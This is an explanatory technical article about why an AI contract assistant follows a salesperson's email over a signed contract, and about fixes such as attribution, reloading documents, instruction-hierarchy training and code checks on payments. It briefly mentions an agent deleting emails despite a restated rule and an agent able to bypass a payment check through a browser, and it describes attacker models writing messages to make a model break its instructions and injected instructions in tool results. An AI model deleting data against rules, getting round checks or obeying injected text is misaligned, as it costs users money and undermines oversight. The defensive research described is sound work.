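
Asking the assistant why it answered 30 days is a poor substitute for these checks. It would write its explanation from its current context, which includes the reviewer's question, and the explanation might not match what caused the original answer.

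### Finding the cause by removing passages

Deleting documents by hand is practical when there are two, but an agent's context may contain hundreds of passages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, automated the process. Their method splits the context into sentences and creates, for example, 32 versions of it, each with a random half of the sentences missing. For each version, it calculates the probability p that the model would produce its original answer. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

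log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is 1 if the version includes that sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 versions can be enough for a context of 98 sentences.

In an invented example, suppose the answer is "30 days", b is −2, the email's weight is 4 and the contract's weight is −1. With both documents, the total is 1, which gives a probability of 73%. Removing only the email lowers the total to −3 and the probability to 5%. Removing only the contract raises the total to 2 and the probability to 88%. The contract influenced the model, but much less than the email.

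Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that caused an answer from text that supports it. An assistant's citations usually point to supporting text. If the assistant misreads clause 14.2 as 54 days, no text supports that answer, but their method, ContextCite, should still trace the answer to the clause.

In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the context, the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An ordinary email may be harder to identify as the cause of a failure, because it isn't written to have a strong effect the way an attacker's text is.

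Repeated text is a particular problem for the method. If seven copies of the email are in the context, deleting one changes little because the other six remain. When each version keeps a random half of the context, all seven copies are missing from only one version in 128 on average, so a set of 32 versions has a 22% chance of including one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise that their equation may fail when many sources contain the same information. For an email thread, the reviewer should group the copies and remove them together.

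The method can also miss an indirect cause. Suppose the assistant writes, "The term is 30 days. Payment is due on July 10." The date follows from the first sentence, so it may not change if the reviewer removes the email but keeps that sentence. The reviewer should look for the cause of the first wrong statement in the reply.

ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which not every commercial service provides. Without it, a reviewer can still remove groups of passages and count how often the answer changes.

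### The dispute over attention weights

Engineers with access to a model's internals may want to check which document received the most attention weight as a shortcut, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often had little relation to other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. If a model that attends mostly to an email would give the same answer while attending mostly to a contract, its high attention on the email doesn't seem to explain the answer.

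Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. A prediction may have several valid explanations, so finding another set of weights that produces it doesn't prove that the original set is meaningless. They also found that a simpler network did better with the learned weights than without them. It did poorly with the alternative weights, which suggests that the learned weights contained real information. On some datasets, however, equal weights for all words worked about as well as the learned ones, so attention could hardly explain the predictions there.

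Experiments that removed attention also gave mixed results. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes experiments in which Serrano and Smith found that the words with the highest attention weights usually influenced the output more than those with the lowest. But they often had to remove many words before the model's decision changed.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this early work concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has many attention heads in many layers, so neither side's results apply directly to the clerk's assistant. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either position.

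Cohen-Wang and colleagues ranked the sentences in a context by a transformer's attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers. They tested the ranking by removing the top sentences, and it did nearly as well as ContextCite's ranking for Llama-3-8B but much worse for Phi-3-mini. Attention weights can therefore be a good guide to the text that matters in one model but not in another, and a reviewer can't tell which is the case without removing the text.

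Some researchers now use attention this way too. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention scores as a partial explanation of which sentences in a legal case led a model to predict a statute, then checks them by deleting the highest-scoring sentences. In the clerk's case, high attention on the email would be a good reason to delete the email first, but the reviewer would still need to see whether the answer changed.

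## Correcting the failure by changing what the model is given

The team can choose a fix once a reviewer knows why the assistant answered 30 days. Instructing the model to trust the contract can't help if the contract was never in its input, and adding a second copy of the contract may do little if the model already had the contract and used the email anyway.

### When the governing document is missing

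The most direct remedy is to reload the document just before the agent acts. When the clerk's agent is about to schedule a payment, the harness can look up the supplier's contract number and give the agent the payment clause and any signed amendment to it. The harness should read both from the contract archive, because a copy saved earlier in the session may be out of date.

Retrieving documents by contract number is safer than searching for similar text. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that similarity search returns at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it returns every passage a question needs. In a pilot with 50 questions about news articles, missing passages limited the results more than the models' reading did. A similarity search using the clerk's question could easily return clause 14.2 without the amendment.

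Search tools also cut documents into short pieces, which can separate a clause from its title and date. In one test, Banerjee and colleagues added each scientific paper's title and abstract to the passages retrieved from it. A harness can likewise add a contract's title, status and effective date to each retrieved clause.

In long sessions, the harness can pin the rule so that no summary drops it. Chen's method also checks after each summary that the context still contains the rule. With this method, agents never broke the relevant rule when it was among 15 others. They broke it in 2% of sessions when a tool result contained a false notice that the policy had been withdrawn.

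Asking the summariser to preserve rules is less reliable than using a separate extractor. When Wang and colleagues tried both on long chat histories, the summaries kept fewer than 40% of the rules, and the extractor kept far more. Summarising sooner helped in one set of agent sessions, where summaries kept about 90% of rules when the context was only 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew. But summarising sooner also means summarising more often, and each summary is another chance to lose a rule.

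Before a payment, an ordinary program can search the final input for the clause and its version number, and stop the agent if either is missing. This check takes little compute, but passing it doesn't mean the model will use the clause. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule didn't always stop the agent from deleting emails.

Reloading adds few tokens if the harness loads only what the action requires. Reloading a 100-token clause at each of 50 steps adds 5,000 tokens to a session, while reloading a 20,000-token contract each time adds a million.

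### When the document is present but unused

If the contract is in the context and the model overlooks it, the team can move it or point the model to it. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* tested both remedies in January 2026 on five models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each question required facts from two of 18 documents. The researchers divided the 18 positions into beginning, middle and end groups of six.

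When both facts were in the same group, the distance between them typically changed accuracy by no more than 3 points. Their position in the context mattered more. Moving both from the beginning to the end lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points on questions about Wikipedia pages. When the facts were in different groups, accuracy fell to about the level of the worse group, which the researchers call the "Weakest Link Law".

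Under the Weakest Link Law, moving only one of two necessary documents to a good position would bring almost no gain. If a model instead found each document independently, 90% of the time in a good position and 60% of the time in a bad one, moving one of two badly placed documents would raise its chance of finding both from 36% to 54%. "Law" is a strong word for a pattern in five small models, but the pattern is a good reason to move all the necessary passages together. For example, the clerk's due date may depend on both the amendment's 60 days and a clause in the contract that defines when the period starts.

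The researchers also added a written attention instruction before the documents, telling the model that two named documents contained the answer and that it should use them as its main reference. When the instruction named the right documents, accuracy on the Wikipedia questions rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points for facts in the end group.

When the instruction named the wrong documents, accuracy on these questions fell and the replies became about twice as long. On a second set of questions, about invented news events, wrong instructions did no harm. Qwen3-8B with reasoning also kept its accuracy when the instruction was wrong, though it used about five times as many tokens as without reasoning.

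The researchers knew which documents contained the answer, but a harness rarely has that information. The clerk's harness could have it, because the archive records which documents set the payment term. But if the harness still points to the January contract after the amendment takes effect, it will direct the model to the wrong source. The experiment also tested whether models could find facts, and they didn't have to decide which document was authoritative, so the gains may not carry over to cases where a contract and an email disagree.

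### Where to put documents and reminders

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents near the top of the input, above the instructions and the question, when the material exceeds about 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's earlier guidance reported that putting the question at the end could improve answers by up to 30% in tests. The current advice on long documents omits that figure, and a team shouldn't expect a gain of that size. The advice also doesn't cover whether the contract or the email should come first, since both would go above the question.

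Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes reminders that the harness adds as system messages during a session, when they become relevant. For example, the harness could add "The clerk has not approved this invoice" just before a payment. The model gives these messages the authority of the company that runs the application, and later system messages take precedence over earlier ones.

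The harness can set such a reminder to disappear from the model's input when the next user message or tool result arrives. It can send a new copy when needed without filling the context with old ones. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed right after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to resist instructions hidden in tool results. A team that uses either model should test whether its reminders work in that position.

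Anthropic warns against putting retrieved documents in a system message, because the model would treat any instructions in them as coming from the operator. The harness should therefore reload the contract as a document or tool result, and use the system message only for its own reminder.

Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's main programming interface puts the text from its "instructions" field after the rest of the input, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. OpenAI recommends using this field for guidance on the current request and putting reusable instructions in a developer message at the start. A team that upgrades to GPT-6.2 should repeat its tests of order, because a precedence rule in that field may have moved from the start of the context to the end without anyone editing it.

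Placing text late can give it more influence whether or not it has authority. If the harness reloads clause 14.2 and the agent then searches the clerk's mailbox, the salesperson's email will come after the clause, and a model that gives more weight to later messages will follow the email. Hidden instructions in a web page would gain the same advantage. The harness can reduce this risk by reloading the clause after the last search and immediately before the payment.

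Reloading the clause after every search would be a poor substitute, because the repeated copies would give the old figure more influence when an amendment arrives. Placing the clause late can also backfire when the texts share a message, because the WhoWins models usually followed the first instruction in that case. The team should therefore test the reloaded clause in two separate cases, one where an email follows it and one where a valid amendment does.

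### Quoting the clause first

The assistant can also quote the governing clause before it answers. Anthropic recommends this for long documents because it helps the model focus on the relevant passages. The clerk could write, "Quote the clause that sets the payment term for this invoice, name its document, and then answer."

Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar method in which models had to give the line numbers that supported each answer. They describe citation as a "reasoning scaffold", meaning it can help a model reach the answer as well as let a person check it. But when an answer depended on two passages, the models often left out some of the evidence. For example, the assistant might cite the amendment's 60 days but omit the line that limits this term to invoices issued from October 1.

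A model may also accept a passage just because it is on the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) studied this in legal citations, where a cited page can come from the right case but fail to support the claim. The researchers told models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and that the page supported the specific claim, and gave them an example of a related but wrong page. The models then caught 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points more of the hardest bad citations in one dataset, and 6.5 to 35.5 points more in another.

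Quoting makes replies longer and slower, and it doesn't show that the quoted source is authoritative. The assistant can quote the salesperson's email accurately and still give the wrong payment term. The request should therefore cover the document's status as well as its words.

### When another text overrides the document

If the model has read the contract and still follows the email, the context should state which source prevails. In Xu and Wu's study, one sentence reversed most of the coding agents' choices. A good starting point is a plain sentence with a reason, such as "Use signed documents for payment terms, because salespeople cannot change them."

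Anthropic advises giving the reason for an instruction so that the model can apply it to new cases. It also suggests replacing phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST" with ordinary wording in prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because these models may overuse a tool when the wording is too emphatic. This advice concerns tools, but an emphatic precedence rule might similarly make the assistant reject a valid amendment.

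The model can apply the rule only if its input shows which documents are signed and when they apply. Anthropic recommends wrapping each document in tags, with its source and other details in separate fields. For contracts, those details should include status, scope and effective date. It is better to leave out the date a tool downloaded the file, because that date misled several models in the experiments on collection dates.

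If the archive is wrong, a clear label makes the error more persuasive. An email may also contain text that imitates a label, such as "Status: in force". The harness should write the labels from its own records and convert any tags inside a document to ordinary text, so that a sender can't add an official-looking field.

For agents that handle payments or financial records, Anthropic provides a longer instruction to keep the figures in the documents on file as the main version and put any unsupported change in a separate, labelled scenario. With this instruction, the salesperson's email would not override the 45 days on file. But someone still has to keep the archive current. If the signed amendment is in a director's inbox and nobody has filed it, the agent will keep the old term, even if the clerk correctly reports the change.

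Another option is to remove old versions and irrelevant text. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.5% of the Wikipedia questions correctly when it had only the two necessary documents, but an average of 23.3% when it also had 16 others. This 17-point loss was larger than the gain from any attention instruction. The extra documents were distractors, not outdated versions, so removing outdated versions could have a larger or smaller effect. Qwen3-8B with reasoning did at least as well with the extra documents as without them.

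Removing text also has risks, because an auditor may still need the January term and the clerk may need a warning about an email she has already read. The harness should therefore choose which versions to give the model for each question and leave the archive intact.

Leaving a document out at the start is also easier than deleting it later. For accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, Anthropic by default rejects Claude Fable 5.1 requests that delete or edit an earlier message. Developers can instead choose to allow the change and have the model lose the reasoning that followed the edited message. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also drops saved reasoning after such edits, which can make answers worse and cause the model to repeat work.

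Anthropic's own tools can clear old tool results without this penalty, but a general rule for clearing them might delete the contract and leave the newer email. A harness can also add a message stating which version no longer applies, or start a fresh context with only the current documents and a summary of the work.

### What extra text costs

Most of these remedies add text, and a study of instruction files for coding agents shows that this has a drawback even when the text is accurate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known software projects and 138 from less familiar ones. It compared agents that had no instruction file with agents that had one written by a language model. For the less familiar projects, it also tested the files their developers had written.

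| Comparison with no file | Average change in tasks solved | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, well-known projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated file, less familiar projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Developers' file, less familiar projects | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

The generated files lowered the success rate in five of the eight combinations of agent and task set. This is weak evidence of harm, because if the files had no effect and each result were equally likely to go up or down, at least five of eight would go down 36% of the time. None of the three average changes in success was statistically significant. The generated files clearly increased cost, and the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

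The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and searched more files. Most of the generated files included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

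Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to necessary instructions that the project doesn't already contain. This is sensible advice for the contract assistant too. A general description of the company's archive would probably make the assistant do more work, while a rule about who can change payment terms gives it information it can't find elsewhere.

The study measured whether the code passed its tests, not whether the agents followed the right source when two conflicted. Each agent tried each task only once, and newer models have since replaced those in the study. The text could still be worth a 20% increase in cost if it prevents wrong payments, but a team should confirm that it does.

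### The contract assistant's context, before and after

Suppose the clerk asks in October how long the company has to pay an invoice issued on October 10. The right answer is 60 days, under the September amendment. The assistant receives the following, in this order:

| Part | Before |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "IMPORTANT: Always use the most up-to-date information." |
| Summary of earlier work | "Reviewed the supplier's contract and noted the payment terms." |
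| August draft | 90 days |
| June email | "FINAL TERMS", 30 days, with six replies that quote it |
| Question | "How long do we have to pay the October 10 invoice?" |

The context doesn't contain the right answer. The instruction steers the model toward the draft because the draft is the newest text, and the repeated copies steer it toward the email. In a better version, the documents come first.

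| Part | After |
|---|---|
| January contract, clause 14.2 | 45 days. Signed by both companies. Applies to invoices issued before October 1. |
| September amendment | 60 days. Signed by both companies. Applies to invoices issued from October 1. |
| June email, one copy | 30 days. The sender cannot change the contract. |
| Instruction | "Use the signed document that covers the invoice's issue date, because salespeople cannot change payment terms. Mention any other figure the clerk may have seen. If no signed document applies, ask." |
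| Question | "How long do we have to pay the October 10 invoice? First quote the clause that sets the term and name its document." |

The harness loaded the contract and the amendment from the archive because the summary had lost both figures. The contract stays in the context because the clerk may ask about a September invoice next. The labels come from the signature log and state which invoices each term covers, so the assistant doesn't have to guess from the dates.

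One copy of the email is enough for the assistant to warn the clerk about the 30 days. The six replies only repeat the email. The draft never took effect, so the harness leaves it out.

The new instruction replaces a preference for recent text with a test of authority and scope. It comes after the documents, as Anthropic advises for long inputs. The order matters little for excerpts this short, but it could matter for the full contract. The assistant should tell the clerk that payment is due on December 9, and the quotation lets her check that answer against the amendment.

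If the team makes all these changes at once, it will not know which ones helped. It can first load the missing documents and run its matched cases, then add the labels, the instruction and the request for a quotation one at a time. It can drop any addition that makes no difference.

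## Correcting the failure in the model or checking its actions

The assistant may still answer "30 days" even when its context contains the signed terms and a clear precedence rule. The team can then train the model differently, change how it processes its input, or check its actions before they take effect.

The choice between correcting the model and checking its actions depends on what the team controls. Companies that build models can train them on a large scale, and a team with an open-weight model can train it further or change its internal computations. A team that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't access its internals, but it can add checks to its own harness.

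### Training a model to rank instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, such as an order never to reveal a PIN, and a blank for a lower-ranking message. A separate attacker model fills the blank with a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, checks whether it worked, and revises it a limited number of times. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final version several times, a short Python program scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

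A model could earn a high score on many of these tasks by refusing everything. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password that the instructions describe as not confidential. Refusing these counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's average score on tests of unnecessary refusal was 83% instead of 95%.

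| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisting commands hidden in tool results (OpenAI's internal test) | 44% | 100% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded (lower is better) | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

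The gains were large and extended to kinds of tasks not in the training set. The last row shows slightly worse performance in ordinary conversations.

Training can also alter which changes to the context are worthwhile. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one made the original GPT-5-Mini more reliable but slightly less capable. After training, such additions helped less and reduced capability more, and some made the model less reliable. A team that moves to a new model should therefore test these additions again.

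### Hierarchies with more levels

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a five-level hierarchy. From highest to lowest, the levels are the platform's rules, the developer's instructions, a user's saved settings, the user's messages, and data from tools.

Most of their roughly 8,700 training examples contain a conflict and two replies, one that follows the higher-ranking instruction and one that follows the lower. Training minimises this loss:

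loss = −log σ(βΔ − δ)

Here Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the correct reply and away from the wrong one, β is 0.1, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin δ makes training push harder when a violation is more serious:

δ = 0.3 × (levels between the two instructions) × (levels below the one that should win)

If a tool result conflicts with a platform rule, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4, or 4.8. If it conflicts with a user's message, δ is 0.3 × 1 × 1, or 0.3, the smallest value for any pair of levels. The clerk's ban on paying invoices without her approval is a user message, so a tool result containing an instruction to pay would have a δ of only 0.3, even though following it would cost money.

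Bolliger and Jäger report that this margin improved the model's average compliance across all ten pairs of levels and led to half as many unnecessary refusals as training without a margin. They showed this for one small model on a test they built.

A company can't retrain a model every time it changes how it ranks instructions, so it would be useful if models could follow a ranking given in the prompt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 853 tasks and up to 12 levels of priority. Each conflicting instruction had a numbered tag, and a rule at the start gave priority to lower numbers. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

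These scores understate how often models followed individual instructions, because a reply had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass. Each coding task had six winning instructions. A model that followed each one 92% of the time, independently, would pass 61% of those tasks, about what GPT-5.4 achieved with high reasoning effort.

The models' sensitivity to the format of the tags is more troubling. When the researchers replaced the ranks with scores, so that higher numbers prevailed, the pass rate on coding tasks fell by 8.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6. If a harness labels documents with authority numbers, a developer could therefore change the model's answers just by changing the numbering. Laddha and colleagues point out that all the tags were in one message, so the benchmark doesn't show how the tags interact with message roles.

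### Whether training teaches more than obedience

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a series of filters on the model's reply. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set that the instructions from role i allow. Starting with the highest role:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message requires English and the user demands French, no reply can satisfy both, so the user's demand has no effect. But the contract and the salesperson's email contain no instructions, so "45 days" and "30 days" both comply with every instruction, and training on this policy does not teach the model to choose the right one.

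The training doesn't teach the model to update correctly either. In every conflict, the model should follow the instruction the researchers wrote in advance rather than the attacker's later message. It never sees a case where a later document validly replaces an earlier one. More training of this kind might make missed updates more common, if Xu and Wu are right that coding agents follow outdated instruction files because they receive those files as instructions.

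A training set for the clerk's problem would need matched cases like those in the team's tests. A program could score the answers, since the correct number of days is known. Some evidence suggests that adding such cases would help. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) added a type of conflict that earlier training sets lacked, in which two instructions set incompatible goals. Training on these examples improved compliance on four benchmarks, even though the examples don't resemble ordinary use.

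Including both kinds of case doesn't guarantee good judgement, however, as the mixed results of Varlamov and colleagues' training on tool results show.

### Making the order of documents irrelevant

A team that runs its own model can change the attention calculation without any training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, designed a method called PINE that makes the model's output independent of the order of the documents. It counters the effects of the causal mask and of positional encoding. The developer marks where each document begins and ends, and every layer then performs these steps:

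1. Let every document attend to all the others, including those that come later in the input. Within a document, each token still attends only to itself and earlier tokens.
2. Take one document, or one token after the documents, as the reader. Measure how strongly it attends to each document, leaving position out of the calculation and adjusting for the document's length.
3. Give the reader the last position. Put the document with the highest score closest to it and the one with the lowest score furthest away.
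4. Calculate attention with these new positions, then repeat for the next reader.

Suppose that, for the clerk's question, the amendment scores 0.5, the contract 0.3 and the email 0.2. PINE places the amendment closest to the question and the email furthest away. The scores don't depend on the original order, so shuffling the documents doesn't change where PINE places them.

But the scores don't measure authority. If the email scores highest, PINE will place it closest to the question regardless of the input order, and the assistant may consistently answer 30 days. PINE is also unsuitable when order carries meaning, such as when a notice says that it replaces "the terms above".

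PINE's 2024 results were mixed. It raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers to reasoning problems from 78.9% to 87.6%. On questions with retrieved documents, it gained 1.2 points on average with 10 documents but lost 2 points with 20. Processing took about twice as long as normal with two texts and eight times as long with 20 documents, although the researchers hadn't optimised their code.

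Correcting position bias now has less to offer on simple searches for a fact. In the 2026 test by Li and colleagues, moving the document with the answer barely affected GPT-5.2 in English. PINE might help more when two documents conflict, but its 2024 tests didn't cover such conflicts.

### Scaling one hidden dimension

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a method that takes less computation. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a channel is one place in that list. They found channels whose values rise or fall steadily from the start of the text to the end, so these channels carry information about position.

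Their program searches for such channels, keeps the ten with the smoothest curves, and tests each on 100 examples. It then multiplies the best channel by a factor such as 0.5, 0 or −1. The program applies this change only to the attention calculation for the last token, because changing the channel throughout the model made performance unstable.

The method improved results by up to 15.2% on a test of facts in different positions. Yu and colleagues report minimal side effects on general knowledge questions and on a task of putting events in order. The ordering task matters because a model needs some information about position to recognise that a user has changed an earlier instruction. The models, including Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, are now old, and a new model would need a new search.

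### Steering the model towards chosen text

Attention steering increases the weight that some attention heads give to a marked passage. For example, a head might give 20% of its attention to the contract, 50% to the email and 30% to everything else. Multiplying the contract's weight by five and rescaling the total to 100% raises the contract's share to about 56% and lowers the email's to about 28% and the rest to about 17%.

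This could help if the model overlooks the contract, but someone must first choose which passage to emphasise. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, recommends including a test in which the emphasised passage is wrong. Marking an outdated contract would do the same kind of harm as a written instruction telling the model to attend to it.

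The review also covers context-aware decoding, which favours answers that become more likely when the model has the passage. One version ranks answers by:

(probability with the passage)² / probability without it

Suppose a user asks who directs a museum, and the passage names a former director. With the passage, the model gives the current director a probability of 50% and the former one 40%. Without it, the figures are 70% and 10%. The model would normally name the current director, but the formula gives her a score of 0.36 and the former director 1.6. The method therefore picks the wrong name, because the passage raised the former director's probability and lowered the current director's.

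Huang argues that an experiment that rewards a model for following any supplied passage teaches a different behaviour from one that requires it to reject outdated or misleading evidence. He proposes testing the same question with a genuine update, a plausible false update and insufficient evidence. This would show whether a method improves the model's judgement or just makes it easier to persuade.

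Counting corrections and new errors separately also helps. Suppose the clerk's assistant answers 60 of 100 cases correctly. One method fixes 20 of the 40 errors but makes 12 right answers wrong, while another fixes 8 errors and introduces none. Both raise the score to 68, but the first causes errors in a fifth of the cases the assistant used to answer correctly.

Side effects can also affect unrelated tasks. Huang cites a 2023 experiment that changed selected attention heads in a Llama model. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, but the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing a model's authority direction carries a similar risk.

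### Turning written rules into code

An external check doesn't depend on whether the model attended to the right text. *ContextCov* describes a tool that converts an instruction file for coding agents into Python checks. The tool keeps each rule's headings, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete sentence and sorts it by type, and a coding agent writes the check.

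Some checks intercept a command before it runs. For example, VS Code's instructions prohibit "npm run compile", so a check blocks it and tells the agent what to do instead. Other checks search new code for prohibited patterns or look for forbidden connections between parts of the program.

On 300 software tasks, agents followed 88.3% of the rules when they had this feedback, 67.0% when they had only the written instructions, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed their work. The model's reviews cost 3.4 times as much as the feedback.

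The checks enforce whatever is in the file, even if it is out of date. If a developer edits one section, the tool regenerates only the checks for that section, so updates take little work. But if nobody edits the file, the checks stop an agent from departing from an outdated instruction that it might otherwise have questioned.

### Checking a payment against the contract

A similar program can check the clerk's agent. It compares each proposed payment with the signed terms and the accounting records:

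```
When the agent proposes a payment:
  Find the invoice's supplier, amount and issue date in the records.
  Find all signed payment terms in force for that supplier and issue date.
  If there are none, HOLD the payment and ask the clerk.
  If there are several, use the one with the latest effective date.
  Due date = issue date + number of days in that term.
  If the clerk has not approved the invoice, HOLD and ask her.
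  If the amount is wrong or the date is not the due date,
    HOLD and show her the clause.
  Otherwise, PAY.
```

Suppose the agent follows the June email and schedules payment of the October 10 invoice for November 9, 30 days later. The program finds the contract and the amendment, chooses the amendment, calculates a due date of December 9, and holds the payment. It would do the same if the agent had invented the 30-day term.

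The program must get the issue date and the terms from the company's records. If the agent supplied them, it could repeat its error in the data that the program uses to catch that error. The payment tool must also be the agent's only way to pay. If the agent can open the bank's website in a browser, it can bypass the check on the tool.

The check covers only payments, so the assistant could still tell the clerk that she has 30 days. The check also can't catch a payment that the agent never proposes, so the company needs a daily search for approved invoices that are nearly due.

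### Rules that code can't check

Code works well for rules about dates, amounts, recipients and commands because it can compare exact values. It can't reliably determine whether an email describes a genuine concession or whether a payment is "unusual" in the sense the clerk meant. The company could define "unusual" as more than twice the supplier's average invoice, but this would replace the clerk's rule with a narrower one, so she should approve the change.

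A VS Code rule of this kind bans one component from using another's stored data as a shortcut. *ContextCov*'s tool asks a language model to judge such cases and only issues a warning, because the model may be wrong.

Guo and colleagues also used a second copy of their trained model to judge whether replies followed the hierarchy. Human attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks with this check and 11.7% without it. Each group had fewer than 270 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. The second copy may also share the first one's weaknesses.

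### Flagging conflicts with a classifier

A separate classifier can look for conflicts before the assistant answers. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 small "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options without writing text. For each of 406 search queries, the models had to decide whether the results agreed, complemented each other, expressed different opinions, included outdated information or included false information.

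The decision models were right in 50 to 67% of cases, compared with 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model. They took less than a second and cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini. When the researchers sent the quarter of queries with the least confident answers to Gemini, eight of the 11 combinations were not clearly worse than Gemini alone and cost 25 to 37% as much. The test was too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

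Some of these classifiers are also sensitive to the order of the search results. Shuffling the results changed the chosen category for 5% of queries with one model and 42% with another. Removing the publication dates made no measurable difference to accuracy. The researchers suggest that the models recognise outdated pages from conflicting values and words such as "former", but the clerk's January contract has no such wording.

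The categories also fit her case poorly because the label "outdated", like ConflictRAG's "temporal" label, would lead the assistant to prefer the newer email. When a conflict is flagged, the assistant should therefore search for signed terms instead of choosing between the conflicting sources.

It is also uncertain how much the flags improve answers. According to one AI judge, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash its own predicted category raised the share of suitable answers from 87.9% to 91.6%, but a second judge found no improvement. Both judges found a clear benefit when the assistant received the correct category, so better classifiers could help.

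### What false alarms cost

Most questions have no serious conflict, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Khatri and colleagues added a false statement to sets of search results that had agreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged false information in 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the originals. Jev 1.13, one of the decision models, flagged it in 66.7% of the altered sets and 17.7% of the originals.

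Suppose ten of the clerk's next 1,000 questions involve a false source, and these rates hold. Gemini would catch about five and raise 31 false alarms. Jev would catch about seven and raise 175. If the clerk had to investigate each flag, using Jev would help her catch about two more false sources but give her 144 more false alarms to investigate, and she might start to dismiss every flag without reading it.

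The exact payment check can raise false alarms too. The program would hold a payment that the clerk wants to make early to get a discount, even though the contract doesn't forbid early payment. She can release it in a few seconds, but if this happens every week, the company should add the discount terms to the archive and the program.

False alarms are less disruptive when the first response is automatic. If the classifier flags a conflict, the harness can reload the signed terms for that invoice and have the assistant answer again. The harness needs to ask the clerk only if no signed term covers the invoice or the new answer still contradicts the records.
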